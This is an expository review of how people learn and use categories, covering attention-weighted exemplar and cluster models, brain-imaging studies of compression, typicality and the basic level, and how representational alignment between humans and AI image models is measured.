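# Human categories as low-dimensional representations for learning, and whether AI systems can inherit them

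## What categories are and why a learner needs them

A child stung by a wasp avoids the next one, even though it differs in size, stripe pattern, and where and when it flies. Treating different things as the same in this way is called categorization. Philosophers took up the subject in antiquity, and psychologists later studied it experimentally. Lupyan (2026), in *Categorization*, names two broad functions for it. One is generalization, which means applying what was learned from earlier encounters to a new object. The other is inference about things not yet observed. For example, someone who decides that an object is an apple can guess how it will taste and that it will bruise if it falls.

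A category is a set of things that a learner treats as alike for some purpose. A concept is the representation, in a mind or a machine, that picks out the category and holds what the learner knows about it. For example, wasps form a category, and a child's concept of a wasp is the child's mental representation of that category. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, would split this definition in two, keeping the word "concept" for the representation and calling the stored knowledge "conceptions", because experiments show that people draw on different pieces of knowledge about the same category on different occasions.

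A representation is the internal form in which a person or a model encodes a thing. An artificial neural network, a program that learns by adjusting many numerical connections, usually represents a picture or a word as a long list of numbers that it computes. Psychologists cannot read a person's representations directly, so they infer them from behaviour. A dimension is one feature along which things can differ, such as size, or one number in a network's list. A representation is low-dimensional if it uses few dimensions compared with the number along which the things differ.

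A list of numbers can serve as a thing's coordinates in a similarity space, where things that a learner judges more alike lie closer together. The learner's behaviour can reflect these distances. Lupyan describes a 1956 experiment in which pigeons learned to associate a green light with food. They pecked most at that green, and less as the light's colour moved away from it.

### What a learner gains and loses by ignoring features

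Suppose the child can notice 20 yes/no features of a small flying thing, such as whether it is striped, whether it buzzes, and whether it is near a window. Each feature doubles the number of possible combinations, so 20 features give 2^20, or 1,048,576. A child who treated every combination as a separate case and met ten new ones a day would need about 287 years to meet them all. If stinging depends on only three of the features, the child has to distinguish only 2^3 = 8 cases. Each case covers 131,072 of the original combinations, so one sting teaches the child about every combination in that case.

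Computer scientists call this rapid growth the curse of dimensionality. *Human Representation Learning* (Radulescu, Shin and Niv, 2021) illustrates it with making tea. If the only thing that matters is whether the water is hot or cold, there are two states to learn about. Adding the material of the mug makes four, sugar or no sugar makes eight, and tea or no tea makes 16. Many algorithms that learn by trial and error estimate the value of each action in each state, so they slow down badly as dimensions are added. Ignoring the mug halves the number of states. It also lets a person apply what they learned about sugar in a red mug to a glass, or to tea at the office.

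None of this would help if features were distributed at random. Rosch's *Principles of Categorization* (1978), a founding text of the modern psychology of categories, bases its account on two principles. The first is economy, meaning that a category system should give "maximum information with the least cognitive effort". These goals conflict, since finer categories support more predictions but coarser ones take less effort to use. The second principle is that the perceived world has structure. Wings occur with feathers more often than with fur, and things that look like chairs are usually good for sitting on, so a learner who notices a few features can predict many others. Rosch deliberately wrote "perceived", because the structure a learner finds depends on what it can perceive. Dogs can distinguish smells that people cannot, and a bat or a bee would presumably find other regularities.

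The arithmetic above also slightly understates the difficulty of learning, because it assumes that the child already knows which three features matter. There are 1,140 ways to choose three features from 20, and the child must learn which choice is right. People do this partly by changing their attention weights, that is, how much each dimension counts when they judge similarity.

But a learner cannot act on information that its representation leaves out. A hoverfly is striped like a wasp but has no sting, and you can tell it from a wasp because it has two wings rather than four. A child whose category is "small, striped and buzzing" will avoid hoverflies too, and no number of harmless hoverflies will teach the child to tell them from wasps until the child's representation includes the number of wings. Formally, if a representation f gives two situations s and t the same internal state, f(s)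 = f(t), then any rule based on that state alone prescribes the same action in both.

Two situations that look the same can call for different actions. As Radulescu and colleagues point out, a cup of tea looks the same before and after someone has sugared it, but adding sugar is a good idea only before. To tell the two situations apart, the learner needs an extra dimension, which has to come from memory. Categories can also be too wide. Lupyan recalls the "Little Albert" study of 1920, in which John B. Watson and a colleague repeatedly paired a white rat with a loud noise in front of an 11-month-old boy. Months later the rat distressed the boy, and so did a rabbit, a fur coat and a bearded Santa Claus mask.

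### Comparing human and machine representations

Any claim that a machine shares human categories needs a way of checking it. Internal encodings can't be compared directly, because one network may encode a photograph in 500 numbers and another in 2,000, with no correspondence between them, and a person provides no numbers at all. Researchers instead check whether the things that lie close together for one system also lie close together for the other. The degree to which two minds or systems agree on which things are similar is called their representational alignment. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, describes the same idea appearing under half a dozen names across cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning.

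The human data are judgments of similarity. The most direct method is to show people two things and ask them to rate how similar the two are. Averaging the ratings across people gives a table with one similarity score for every pair. Another method is to have people arrange pictures on a screen, placing more similar pictures closer together.

In the odd-one-out task, people see three things and pick the one least like the other two, which implies that the remaining pair is the most similar. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) describes the task's practical advantages: participants need not interpret a rating scale in the same way, or put a number on a resemblance at all. The third object also supplies context, and changing it brings out different respects in which the other two are alike. The drawback, as *Improving neural network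 representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) notes, is that choices among three do not directly yield a table of similarities, so researchers first have to fit a statistical model to the choices.

They also need a great many choices. The largest collection in common use covers 1,854 kinds of object from the THINGS picture database. According to *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models* (2024), it holds 4.70 million answers from 12,340 people. But 1,854 objects can form about 1.06 billion different triplets, so the answers cover less than 0.5% of them.

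*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) gives a network the same test as human participants. The researcher feeds in three pictures, takes the list of numbers that the network computes for each, and calculates the cosine similarity of every pair, which equals 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The picture left out of the most similar pair is the network's odd one out. Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets on which the network's choice matches the human choice. Random guessing would give 33%.

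When both sides have a full table, the standard method is representational similarity analysis, which comes from neuroscience and correlates the two tables. For example, a wasp, a bee, a butterfly and a kite make six pairs. Suppose one person rates each pair from 0 (nothing alike) to 10, and an image model yields the cosine similarities in the second table. The figures are invented, and the numbers in brackets rank the pairs from 1 (least alike) to 6 (most alike).

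| One person's ratings | Bee | Butterfly | Kite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasp | 9 (6) | 6 (5) | 1 (1) |
| Bee | | 5 (4) | 2 (2) |
| Butterfly | | | 3 (3) |

| The model's similarities | Bee | Butterfly | Kite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasp | 0.80 (6) | 0.50 (3) | 0.20 (2) |
| Bee | | 0.60 (4) | 0.10 (1) |
| Butterfly | | | 0.70 (5) |

The usual score is Spearman's correlation, which uses only the ranks. The squared differences between the two ranks for each pair are 0, 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, which add up to 10. With n pairs and no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (n(n² − 1)), here 1 − 60/210 = 0.71. Identical rankings would give 1, and unrelated tables would average 0. Pearson's correlation, which uses the values themselves, gives 0.76. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) recommends ranks because there is seldom reason to assume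 a linear relationship between the two scales. It also recommends at least six objects, so the four in this illustration would be too few for a study.

Most of the disagreement in the example is about the butterfly, which the model places nearer to the kite than to either insect, as a network might if it relied heavily on bright colours and a flat outline. This disagreement lowers the score more on the odd-one-out task. The four objects form four triplets, and the person and the model agree on two of them. Given the wasp, the butterfly and the kite, the person picks the kite as the odd one out and the model picks the wasp. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) uses another measure, which is how often the two agree on questions of the form "is a closer to b than to c?" Here the two tables agree in 8 cases out of 12, where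 guessing would give 6. The same pair of tables thus scores 0.71, 50% or 67% depending on the measure, so an alignment score means little unless one knows the measure and what chance would give.

People disagree with one another, so no model can agree with all of them. The best score a model can be expected to reach given that disagreement is called the noise ceiling. For THINGS, researchers collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets. Some triplets were easy (a cat, a dog and a candelabra) and others divided people (a knife, a table and a candelabra). Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues report a ceiling of 67.22%, estimated from the spread of answers. A model that scores 60% is therefore nearly four fifths of the way from guessing to the ceiling.

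Nili and colleagues estimate an upper and a lower bound on the ceiling for correlations. Correlating each person's table with the average of everybody's gives a figure that is slightly too high, because the average includes that person's own answers. Leaving that person out gives a figure that is slightly too low. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) still uses both bounds, for brain recordings as well as similarity judgments. If a model's average correlation with many people were 0.71 and the ceiling were around 0.75, there would be little left to explain. If the ceiling were 0.95, it would be worth looking for a better model. When a model reaches a low ceiling, the data are too noisy to reveal its remaining faults.

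Two reservations apply to all of these methods. First, similarity may not behave like distance. Amos Tversky objected in 1977 that people's similarity judgments shift with context and can be asymmetric. They may judge a to be more like b than b is like a, which no distance allows. But Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that a spatial model can fit human judgments very well if its dimensions stretch and shrink with the context, as *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) recounts. Second, Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues observe that two systems can give the same answers from very different representations, just as two sorting programs can produce identical lists by different procedures. A disagreement is more informative because it shows that the systems differ somewhere, either in their representations or in how they turn them into answers.

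### The question about AI systems

An AI system that learns from pictures or text faces the child's problem on a larger scale, and it must also discard most details. Reducing the number of dimensions doesn't guarantee that it will keep the details people keep. Sucholutsky and Griffiths compare such a mismatch to a meeting between a 16th-century alchemist and a modern chemist. Both know the same materials well, but they would struggle to draw the same lesson from an experiment they watched together, or to explain to each other what they valued. The question is whether AI systems can inherit the human selection of features, and whether their designers should want them to.

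Some researchers hold that designers should build human category structure into AI systems, because a shared picture of the world makes it easier for the systems to learn from people and to act on what people value (value alignment). Others expect any capable system that learns from the same world as people to develop human-like concepts without special effort. Critics think relying on copied human concepts is a mistake, because a copy that matches the original in familiar cases may differ from it in unfamiliar ones.

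## How people learn new categories

Psychologists study how people discover which features matter by inventing categories that nobody could know beforehand and watching people learn them. Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins introduced the standard test in 1961. Their eight items varied in three features, such as colour, size and shape, each with two possible values. Participants saw one item at a time, assigned it to category A or B, and then found out whether they were right.

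There are 70 ways to divide eight items into two groups of four. Most of these differ only in which feature plays which role, so Houser (2024), in *A boundedly rational model for category learning*, counts six distinct structures. The following table shows them as Love, Medin and Gureckis (2004) do in *SUSTAIN*, with colour, size and shape as the three features.

| Item | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
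|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black small triangle | A | A | B | B | B | B |
| Black small square | A | A | B | B | B | A |
| Black large triangle | A | B | B | B | B | A |
| Black large square | A | B | A | A | A | B |
| White small triangle | B | B | A | B | A | A |
| White small square | B | B | B | A | A | B |
| White large triangle | B | A | A | A | A | B |
| White large square | B | A | A | A | B | A |

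In Type I, colour alone determines the category. In Type II, colour and size determine it together. Small black items and large white items are A, and the other four are B, a relation called "exclusive or" (XOR). In Types III, IV and V, colour gives the right answer for six of the eight items, and the learner has to deal with two exceptions. In Type VI, changing any one feature of an item moves it to the other category, so no single feature predicts the category and the learner has to memorize all eight items.

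People learn Type I fastest, then Type II, then Types III to V, and Type VI slowest. *Comparing modes of rule-based classification learning* (Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues, 1994) repeated the experiment with more participants and found the same order.

Type II is easier to learn than Types III, IV and V because the learner can ignore shape, whereas those types require all three features. This is surprising, because Type II should be among the hardest if people learn by gradually associating single features with labels. Someone who went by colour alone would score 75% on Types III, IV and V but only 50% on Type II, where each colour is split evenly between the categories.

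*Category learning in rhesus monkeys* reports that theories based on conditioning predicted the 1961 results poorly, so Shepard and colleagues described people as choosing hypotheses and applying rules, possibly with the help of language. Experiments with animals fit that description. In *Pigeon category learning*, Navarro gave pigeons the six problems and found that more complex structures were generally harder for them too. But the pigeons did poorly on Type II and showed no sign of using rules. Navarro thinks both pigeons and monkeys solve these problems purely from the physical properties of the items. These results don't prove that people use rules, because a learner that stores only examples can also find Type II easy if it can shift its attention.

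### Rules, averages and remembered examples

The first account is that people learn a category by finding a rule. RULEX, a model that Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley published in 1994, starts with rules about a single feature, such as "black means A". If none works well enough, it stores exceptions or tries more complex rules. Besides the 1961 results, the best evidence for this account is how strongly people favour single features. Love and colleagues describe a 1987 study in which people could sort cards into piles however they liked. Participants usually sorted by one feature, such as size, even when the cards fell naturally into two groups that differed in every feature. *Observed attention allocation processes in category learning* (Matsuka and Corter, 2008) points out that people also use simple rules they know to be imperfect. The weakness of the account is that many everyday categories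 have no clear rule.

Prototype theory holds that people store a category's average member, the prototype, rather than a rule, and assign a new item to the category whose prototype it most resembles. The classic evidence comes from experiments with patterns of nine dots. Experimenters placed the dots at random to make a prototype, moved each dot a little to make distorted copies, and trained people on only the copies. People later accepted the prototype, which they had never seen, as a member of the category as readily as the copies they had studied, and often more readily.

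However, an average can also lose the information that matters. Spoons tend to be either large and wooden or small and steel, so the average spoon is medium-sized and half wood, and resembles neither kind. In Type II, each category contains two black and two white items, two small and two large, and two of each shape. The two prototypes are therefore identical, and a learner who kept only the prototypes could only guess. The same learner could master Type IV, where an item is B if it has at least two of the features black, small and triangular. People find Type II easier than Type IV, the reverse of what the theory predicts.

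Exemplar models assume that people store the individual examples (exemplars) and compare each new item with all of them. An unseen prototype can still feel familiar, because it lies close to many stored examples at once. Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed an influential version, the context model, in 1978, and Robert Nosofsky extended it in 1986 as the generalized context model. It has two formulas. The first gives the similarity of a new item x to a stored example y:

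similarity(x, y) = exp(−c × Σ w_k |x_k − y_k|)

Here |x_k − y_k| is the difference between the two items on dimension k, which for a yes/no feature is 0 or 1. The attention weight on that dimension is w_k, and the weights add up to 1. The constant c says how steeply similarity falls with distance. The second formula turns similarity into a choice:

probability of answering A = (summed similarity to stored A examples) / (summed similarity to all stored examples)

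For example, with c = 3 and a weight of 1/3 on each feature, each feature on which two items differ multiplies their similarity by exp(−1), or 0.37. If the learner has stored all eight items, the black small triangle in Type I has a similarity of 1 to its own stored copy. Two other members of category A differ from it in one feature (0.37 each) and one differs in two (0.14), for a total of 1.87. In category B, one item differs in one feature, two differ in two and one differs in all three (0.05), for a total of 0.69. The probability of correctly answering A is 1.87 / (1.87 + 0.69) = 0.73.

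If the learner puts all its attention on colour, every black item has a similarity of 1 to the triangle, and every white item has a similarity of exp(−3), or 0.05. The probability of a correct answer rises to 4 / (4 + 0.20) = 0.95. The learner has stored nothing new, so the whole gain comes from ignoring size and shape.

In Type VI, by contrast, ignoring a feature lowers accuracy. With equal weights, the triangle's own category contributes 1 for the stored copy of the triangle and 0.14 for each of three items that differ from it in two features, for a total of 1.41. The other category contains three items that differ from it in one feature and one that differs in all three, for a total of 1.15. The probability of a correct answer is 0.55. If the learner ignores any feature, the probability falls to exactly 0.50, and more practice would not raise it, as with the wasps and hoverflies, because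 the remaining features occur in the same combinations in both categories.

The next table extends the calculation to all six types, averaging over the eight items. It compares equal weights with the weights that give the highest accuracy.

| Type | Correct, equal weights | Correct, best weights | Best weights (colour, size, shape) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.73 | 0.95 | 1, 0, 0 |
| II | 0.61 | 0.70 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
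| III | 0.67 | 0.67 | about 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 |
| IV | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| V | 0.62 | 0.65 | about 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
| VI | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

With equal weights, Type II is harder for the model than Types III, IV and V, as a theory of pure resemblance would predict. With the best weights, the model reproduces the human order. Type II's advantage over Type IV is small here and depends on c. At c = 6, the best scores are 0.91 for Type II and 0.84 for Type IV. At c = 1, where even quite different items seem alike, Type IV scores higher, at 0.56 to 0.53. So the model explains the human order only if people both shift their attention and discriminate well between items.

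A model with adjustable weights can fit many results after the fact, so it needs tests that leave less free to vary. In *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, people first learned to identify 16 items individually. Nosofsky used their mistakes to place the items in a similarity space, with items closer together if people confused them more often. The same space accurately predicted how people sorted the items in four categorization tasks, provided that attention could change the similarities from task to task. The summed similarities may also explain how people judge whether they have seen an item before, since *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* reports that they are consistent with a wide variety of recognition data.

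### Clusters that grow with the problem

Storing every example takes a lot of memory, and storing one average per category often loses too much detail. Love and colleagues proposed SUSTAIN, a model that stores clusters of similar items. It begins with a single cluster centred on the first item. It assigns each later item to the most similar cluster and uses that cluster to predict the item's category. If the prediction is right, the cluster's centre moves a little towards the item. If it is wrong, the model creates a new cluster centred on the item.

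Suppose a learner has one cluster of small birds and another of four-legged mammals, and then meets a bat. The bat is small and has wings, so the learner calls it a bird. Once somebody corrects the mistake, the learner creates a cluster for the bat and classifies the next similar bat as a mammal.

SUSTAIN also adjusts its attention. For each dimension i, it changes the attention weight λ_i after every item by

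Δλ_i = η × exp(−λ_i d_i) × (1 − λ_i d_i)

where η is the learning rate and d_i is the distance between the item and the winning cluster on that dimension. If they match exactly, d_i is 0 and attention to the dimension rises by η. If they differ completely, d_i is 1, and attention falls whenever λ_i is above its starting value of 1. So the model comes to attend to the dimensions on which the members of a cluster agree.

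On the six problems, SUSTAIN usually ends up with two clusters for Type I, four for Type II, six for each of Types III, IV and V, and eight for Type VI. People find the problems difficult in the same order. SUSTAIN works much like a prototype model when it has one cluster per category, as in Type I, and like an exemplar model when it has one cluster per item, as in Type VI. Love and colleagues name ALCOVE, an exemplar model that learns its attention weights, and RULEX as the only other models known to fit the human results reasonably well. The results on the 1961 problems therefore rule out simple prototypes, but they cannot show whether people store rules, examples or clusters.

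Other experiments distinguish better between the models. In 1983 Medin and colleagues showed people photographs of nine women's faces. One group learned a different first name for each face, and the other learned which of two surnames each woman had. The surname group had only two answers to choose from, but it needed 9.7 rounds of practice on average, compared with 7.1 for the first-name group. Many models cannot produce this result, because they imply that sorting items into categories is never harder than telling them apart. SUSTAIN can, if its description of each face includes a feature unique to that face. Whether grouping things is easier than memorizing them therefore depends on how simple the grouping is and how distinctive the things are.

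John Anderson's 1991 rational model also begins with one cluster and adds more, but it does so to capture the regularities in everything it observes. Anderson based the model on what an ideal statistician would do with the same observations. The model treats a category label as one more feature to predict. To make a prediction, it weighs all its clusters by their probability, whereas SUSTAIN uses only the closest one.

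Love and colleagues make two objections to the rational model. First, people often seem to rely on the most likely cluster alone. Second, the model always serves the same purpose, describing the world's statistics, while people form different concepts from the same items depending on what they are trying to do. For example, people who learn by assigning labels concentrate on the features that distinguish the categories, whereas those who learn by filling in a missing feature concentrate on what is typical of each category. The second objection suggests that a learner's goals also shape its categories, so exposure to the same world may not be enough for different learners to arrive at the same ones.

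Some psychologists think people learn categories in more than one way. In a model called COVIS, people learn simple rules by consciously testing hypotheses, and learn more complex categories through a slower system that works without awareness. Matsuka and Corter cite evidence that separate brain pathways support these two systems. Houser concludes that researchers still disagree about the psychological nature of categories. They agree more about attention, since SUSTAIN and the main exemplar models all need a way to weight some dimensions more than others.

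### How people decide what to ignore

Researchers first estimated attention weights from people's answers. Eye-tracking gives more direct evidence. In 2005, Bob Rehder and Aaron Hoffman repeated the 1961 experiment with each feature in a fixed place on the screen, to record which features people looked at. Most learners looked at all three features at first and later only at the relevant ones. According to Matsuka and Corter, this change tended to come soon after people had stopped making mistakes, so many of them seem to have learned the categories before they narrowed their gaze.

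The generalized context model does not explain how attention changes, because it uses one fixed set of weights. John Kruschke's ALCOVE, published in 1992, adds a learning rule. After each item it adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Galdo, Weichart and colleagues (2022), in *The quest for simplicity in human learning*, use a version of this rule that is easy to write down:

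new w_k = old w_k + γ × (rate at which log P(correct) increases with w_k)

Here γ is a learning rate, and P(correct) is the probability the model assigns to the right answer. In Type I this rule raises the weight on colour, because more attention to colour makes correct answers more likely.

Matsuka and Corter conclude that people care about more than accuracy and weigh the benefit of information against the effort of getting it. They gave learners two features that each predicted the category perfectly. The features were hidden until participants clicked on them, so the researchers could measure how long each person viewed each one. Most learners concentrated on one of the two. The context model doesn't explain this, because it is equally accurate however the learner divides attention between two features that always agree. An error-reducing model such as ALCOVE would predict equal attention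 to both.

Galdo and colleagues tested this idea on five datasets, four of which included eye movements. They compared versions of the model that limited attention in different ways. The evidence consistently favoured versions in which learners attended to as few dimensions as possible, and in which attention to one dimension suppressed attention to others. If this is right, people use fewer dimensions partly to save effort, and may ignore a perfectly informative feature.

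Houser builds the same trade-off into a small neural network called an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. The network must compress three features into two internal units. Training reduces the sum of the reconstruction error and a penalty for representing an item too differently from what earlier experience would suggest. In simulations, the network could still account for human performance on the six problems. This shows that a learner with limited resources could produce the human pattern, but it is not evidence that people learn this way.

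People do not always find the best weights either. In another eye-tracking study, Rehder and Hoffman used a harder problem, the 5/4 task, which has five examples of one category and four of the other, varying in four features. Most participants did not divide their attention in the way that was best under the exemplar and prototype models. Matsuka and Corter caution that the best division depends on the learner's strategy, because someone looking for a simple rule should attend to different features from someone comparing examples. In their own data, learners sometimes looked at different features depending on the item or category, which challenges the assumption that each dimension gets the same attention for every item.

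Attention also cannot create new dimensions. As first presented to a machine-learning audience, *ALCOVE* can stretch or shrink the space along the dimensions it starts with, but not along a diagonal between them. Suppose a category contains the rectangles that are taller than they are wide. A learner that represents height and width separately must attend to both, but it could attend to a single dimension if it represented their ratio. How compact a person's concept can be therefore depends on the features they start with, and natural objects have far more features than the three or four in a typical experiment.

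### What brain scans add

If people learn a simple category by ignoring features, their brain activity might become simpler too. Mack, Preston and Love (2020), in *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex compression during concept learning*, tested this in 23 volunteers. Each volunteer learned to sort the same eight pictures of insects in three ways, which matched Types I, II and VI of the 1961 experiment. The insects had thick or thin legs, thick or thin antennae, and one of two kinds of mouthparts. Since the pictures never changed, any difference in brain activity between the three tasks had to come from what people were trying to learn.

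The volunteers learned inside a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner, which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. Each task had four runs of 32 trials. For each small region of the brain, the researchers recorded the pattern of activity on every trial and then used principal component analysis, which finds the smallest set of new dimensions that captures a given share of the variation. They counted the number of components, k, needed to capture 90% of it, and calculated

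compression = 1 − k/32

A region whose 32 patterns needed 16 components would score 0.5, and one whose patterns needed only eight would score 0.75. The researchers then looked for regions where the effect of the rule's complexity on this score changed as people learned.

As people learned, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, became more compressed for simpler rules than for complex ones. Average activity there showed no such pattern, which counts against the explanation that harder tasks simply made the region more active. The components of this activity also distinguished the two categories increasingly well, so the compression seems to have been related to the task.

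The researchers also fitted SUSTAIN to each volunteer's answers to estimate how selectively they attended. People whose activity was more compressed on a given task tended to attend more selectively, even after controlling for accuracy, rule complexity and stage of learning (coefficient 0.168, 95% interval 0.072 to 0.277).

Every volunteer learned the hardest rule first, so complexity was partly mixed up with practice. Mack and colleagues therefore repeated their analyses with only the two simpler rules, whose order varied between people, and report that the results held. For the link with attention, however, they print an interval of −0.082 to 0.368, which includes zero and so does not fit the very small P value (0.0005) beside it. The minus sign may be a misprint.

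The compression score also depends on how noisy the recordings are, because noise adds variation that takes more components to capture. It is therefore not a count of the features a person represents, and the researchers compare scores only within the same person and brain region.

Models such as the generalized context model predict, more specifically, that attention stretches some dimensions and shrinks others. Braunlich and Love (2018), in *Occipitotemporal Representations Reflect Individual Differences in Conceptual Knowledge*, tested this in the visual areas towards the back of the brain. They trained a classifier to identify which value of a feature a person was seeing, such as whether a shape was red or green, from their brain activity. If attention stretches a dimension, its two values should produce more distinct patterns of activity, and the classifier should tell them apart more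 often.

The first data set came from 20 people doing the 5/4 task with abstract shapes. The classifier identified an item's position 91% of the time, its size 70%, its shape 60% and its colour 54%, where guessing would give 50%. Features that a person weighted more heavily were easier to identify, with a slope of 0.08 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16). If the weights run from 0 to 1, as in the context model, accuracy would be about eight percentage points higher for a feature that got all of a person's attention than for one that got none. The second data set, from 21 people sorting insects, gave a slope of 0.09 (0.004 to 0.17).

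Braunlich and Love then shuffled the attention weights among participants 10,000 times. Pairing each participant's brain activity with their own weights gave a steeper slope than 99.4% of the shuffles in the first data set and 97.9% in the second. So the brain activity reflected how each individual approached the task, as well as which features the task made useful. Both slopes are only just distinguishable from zero, though. The insect data also come from the same scanning experiment that Mack and colleagues analysed, so the two studies give less independent support than if they had tested different people.

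Neither study shows that compression causes learning. Both measured brain activity and behaviour without changing either, so the prefrontal cortex might select the relevant features or might reflect a selection made elsewhere. Mack and colleagues acknowledge this, and mention the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, as another place where the compression might happen. They also cite studies showing that patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex have trouble using past rewards to guide their attention. Those studies are better evidence that the region is needed for attending to the right things, but they did not measure compression. To show that compression itself matters, someone would have to disrupt it during learning and find that people then failed to ignore irrelevant features.

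### Learning which features predict reward

In these experiments, learners find out the right category after every answer. Outside the laboratory, people more often find out only whether things went well or badly, and the same choice can lead to different outcomes. Yael Niv and colleagues study how people learn which features matter under these conditions. Their work connects categories to reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error learning that slows down as the number of states grows.

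Suppose someone is picking wild berries that are red or green, large or small, and from sunny or shady bushes. Red berries are sweet 80% of the time and green ones 20% of the time, and size and sunlight make no difference. After 40 berries, a person who treats all eight combinations as separate states has tasted about five of each. Their estimate of how often one kind of red berry is sweet has a typical error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 5), or 18 percentage points. A person who groups the berries by colour treats the category "red berries" as a single state, so every red berry counts towards the same estimate. They have tasted about 20 berries of each colour, and their typical error is 9 points.

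The difficulty is finding out that colour is the right feature. When feedback is always correct, one exception disproves a simple rule. Here one red berry in five is sour anyway, so a single sour one is weak evidence about whether colour matters. The person has to combine evidence from many berries while still choosing which ones to eat.

Radulescu and colleagues consider sorting things into categories and learning to choose among them closely related problems, since a learner can group things that require the same response. They describe a 2015 study in which Niv and colleagues found that learning which features predict reward engages the brain areas people use to direct their attention deliberately. In 2017 Yuan Chang Leong and colleagues measured attention during such a task with eye-tracking and fMRI. The features people attended to affected their choices and what they learned from rewards,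 and the rewards in turn affected what they attended to next.

This loop could trap people, because someone who has stopped attending to a feature may not notice when it becomes useful. Nicolas Schuck and colleagues tested this in 2015. Participants pressed one of two keys depending on where a patch of coloured squares appeared within a frame, and the patch's position was hard to see. Partway through, the experimenters made the patch's colour match the correct key every time, without telling participants. Some participants discovered this and began to use colour, which let them respond faster. Information about colour had increased in their medial prefrontal cortex before their behaviour changed. Other participants never switched to using colour, even after long practice.

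Theories of animal learning disagree about which features should attract attention. Nicholas Mackintosh proposed in 1975 that animals attend to features that have reliably predicted reward. John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall proposed in 1980 that they attend to features whose consequences are still uncertain. Radulescu and colleagues suggest that both may be right, because reliable features are the most useful for choosing what to do now, while there is most to learn about uncertain ones. In either case, the learner selects from features it can already represent. Current models of human attention do not explain how people come to represent a new feature.

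## How people reason with categories

Some members of everyday categories are better examples than others, unlike the items in the 1961 experiment, which all belonged to their categories equally. When Eleanor Rosch asked students in the early 1970s to rate members of familiar categories, they largely agreed that a robin is a very good example of a bird and a penguin a poor one. Psychologists use the term typicality for how good an example of its category something is. People also confirm that a robin is a bird faster than they confirm that a penguin is.

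Rosch and Mervis proposed in 1975 that typicality depends on family resemblance, meaning that a typical member shares many features with other members of its category and few with members of other categories. Familiarity is not the main reason some members seem more typical than others. As the textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* points out, someone may see rugs and tables every day and still find tables much more typical of furniture.

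For the first part, each feature scores one point for every member of the category that has it, and a thing's family resemblance is the total for all its features. In a category made up of a robin, a sparrow, an eagle, a goose and a penguin, all five have feathers, four fly, two are small, two sing and two swim. The robin has every feature except swimming, so it scores 5 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 13. The penguin has only feathers and swimming, so it scores 5 + 2 = 7. Rosch and Mervis calculated these scores from features that students had listed for 20 members of each of six categories. The scores correlated with rated typicality at between 0.84 and 0.94. These correlations do not settle the dispute between prototype and exemplar models, because a penguin is far from both the average bird and most remembered birds.

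Typicality also predicts where people disagree about what belongs to a category. In *Natural categories* (1978), 30 students judged in two separate sessions whether each of 540 things belonged to a given category. They agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, but they disagreed about things of middling typicality, such as bookends, and often changed their own answers about these between sessions. The study concludes that natural categories have no clear boundaries. Differences in typicality alone would not show this, because people rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447 even though odd numbers have a clear boundary.

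### The preferred middle level

A spaniel is also a dog and an animal, but most people who see one call it a dog. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) called this middle level the basic level and tried to explain why people prefer it. They gave 200 students the names of things at three levels, such as "furniture", "chair" and "kitchen chair", and asked them to list each thing's attributes. An attribute counted for a name if at least six of the 20 students who saw that name listed the attribute. Seven judges then corrected the lists. The table gives the number of shared attributes for six of the nine groups, averaged where a level had several names.

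| Group | General name | Middle name | Specific name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 0 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| Tool | 3 | 8.7 | 9.2 |
| Clothing | 2 | 8.3 | 9.7 |
| Vehicle | 1 | 11.7 | 16.8 |
| Fish | 8 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| Bird | 14 | 16.0 | 16.5 |

People can infer almost nothing else about an object from knowing that it is furniture, but they can infer a good deal from knowing that it is a chair, and only a little more from knowing that it is a kitchen chair. Vehicles are a partial exception, since their more specific names added about five attributes. Researchers found a similar jump when they asked people to describe how they move when using things. People described one movement in common for furniture, but about 12 for a chair, table or lamp.

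The middle level is also where people recognize things fastest. In one experiment, students heard a name, saw a picture and pressed a key to show whether the two matched. For matching pairs, they took an average of 535 milliseconds with middle-level names, 591 with general names and 659 with specific ones. In another experiment, the researchers flashed a partly hidden picture on one side of a card and asked students which side it was on. Students were right 81% of the time with no hint and 90% after hearing the middle-level name. The general name did not help, and the specific name helped no more than the middle-level one.

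Children can group things at the middle level before they can group them more broadly. Three-year-olds saw three pictures and had to pick the two that showed the same kind of thing. They were right 99% of the time when the pair matched at the middle level, such as two cats shown with a car. They were right 55% of the time when the pair matched only at the general level, such as two different kinds of vehicle shown with an animal. Guessing would give 33%. The children named the middle-level pairs correctly only 65% of the time, so knowing the words does not explain their success.

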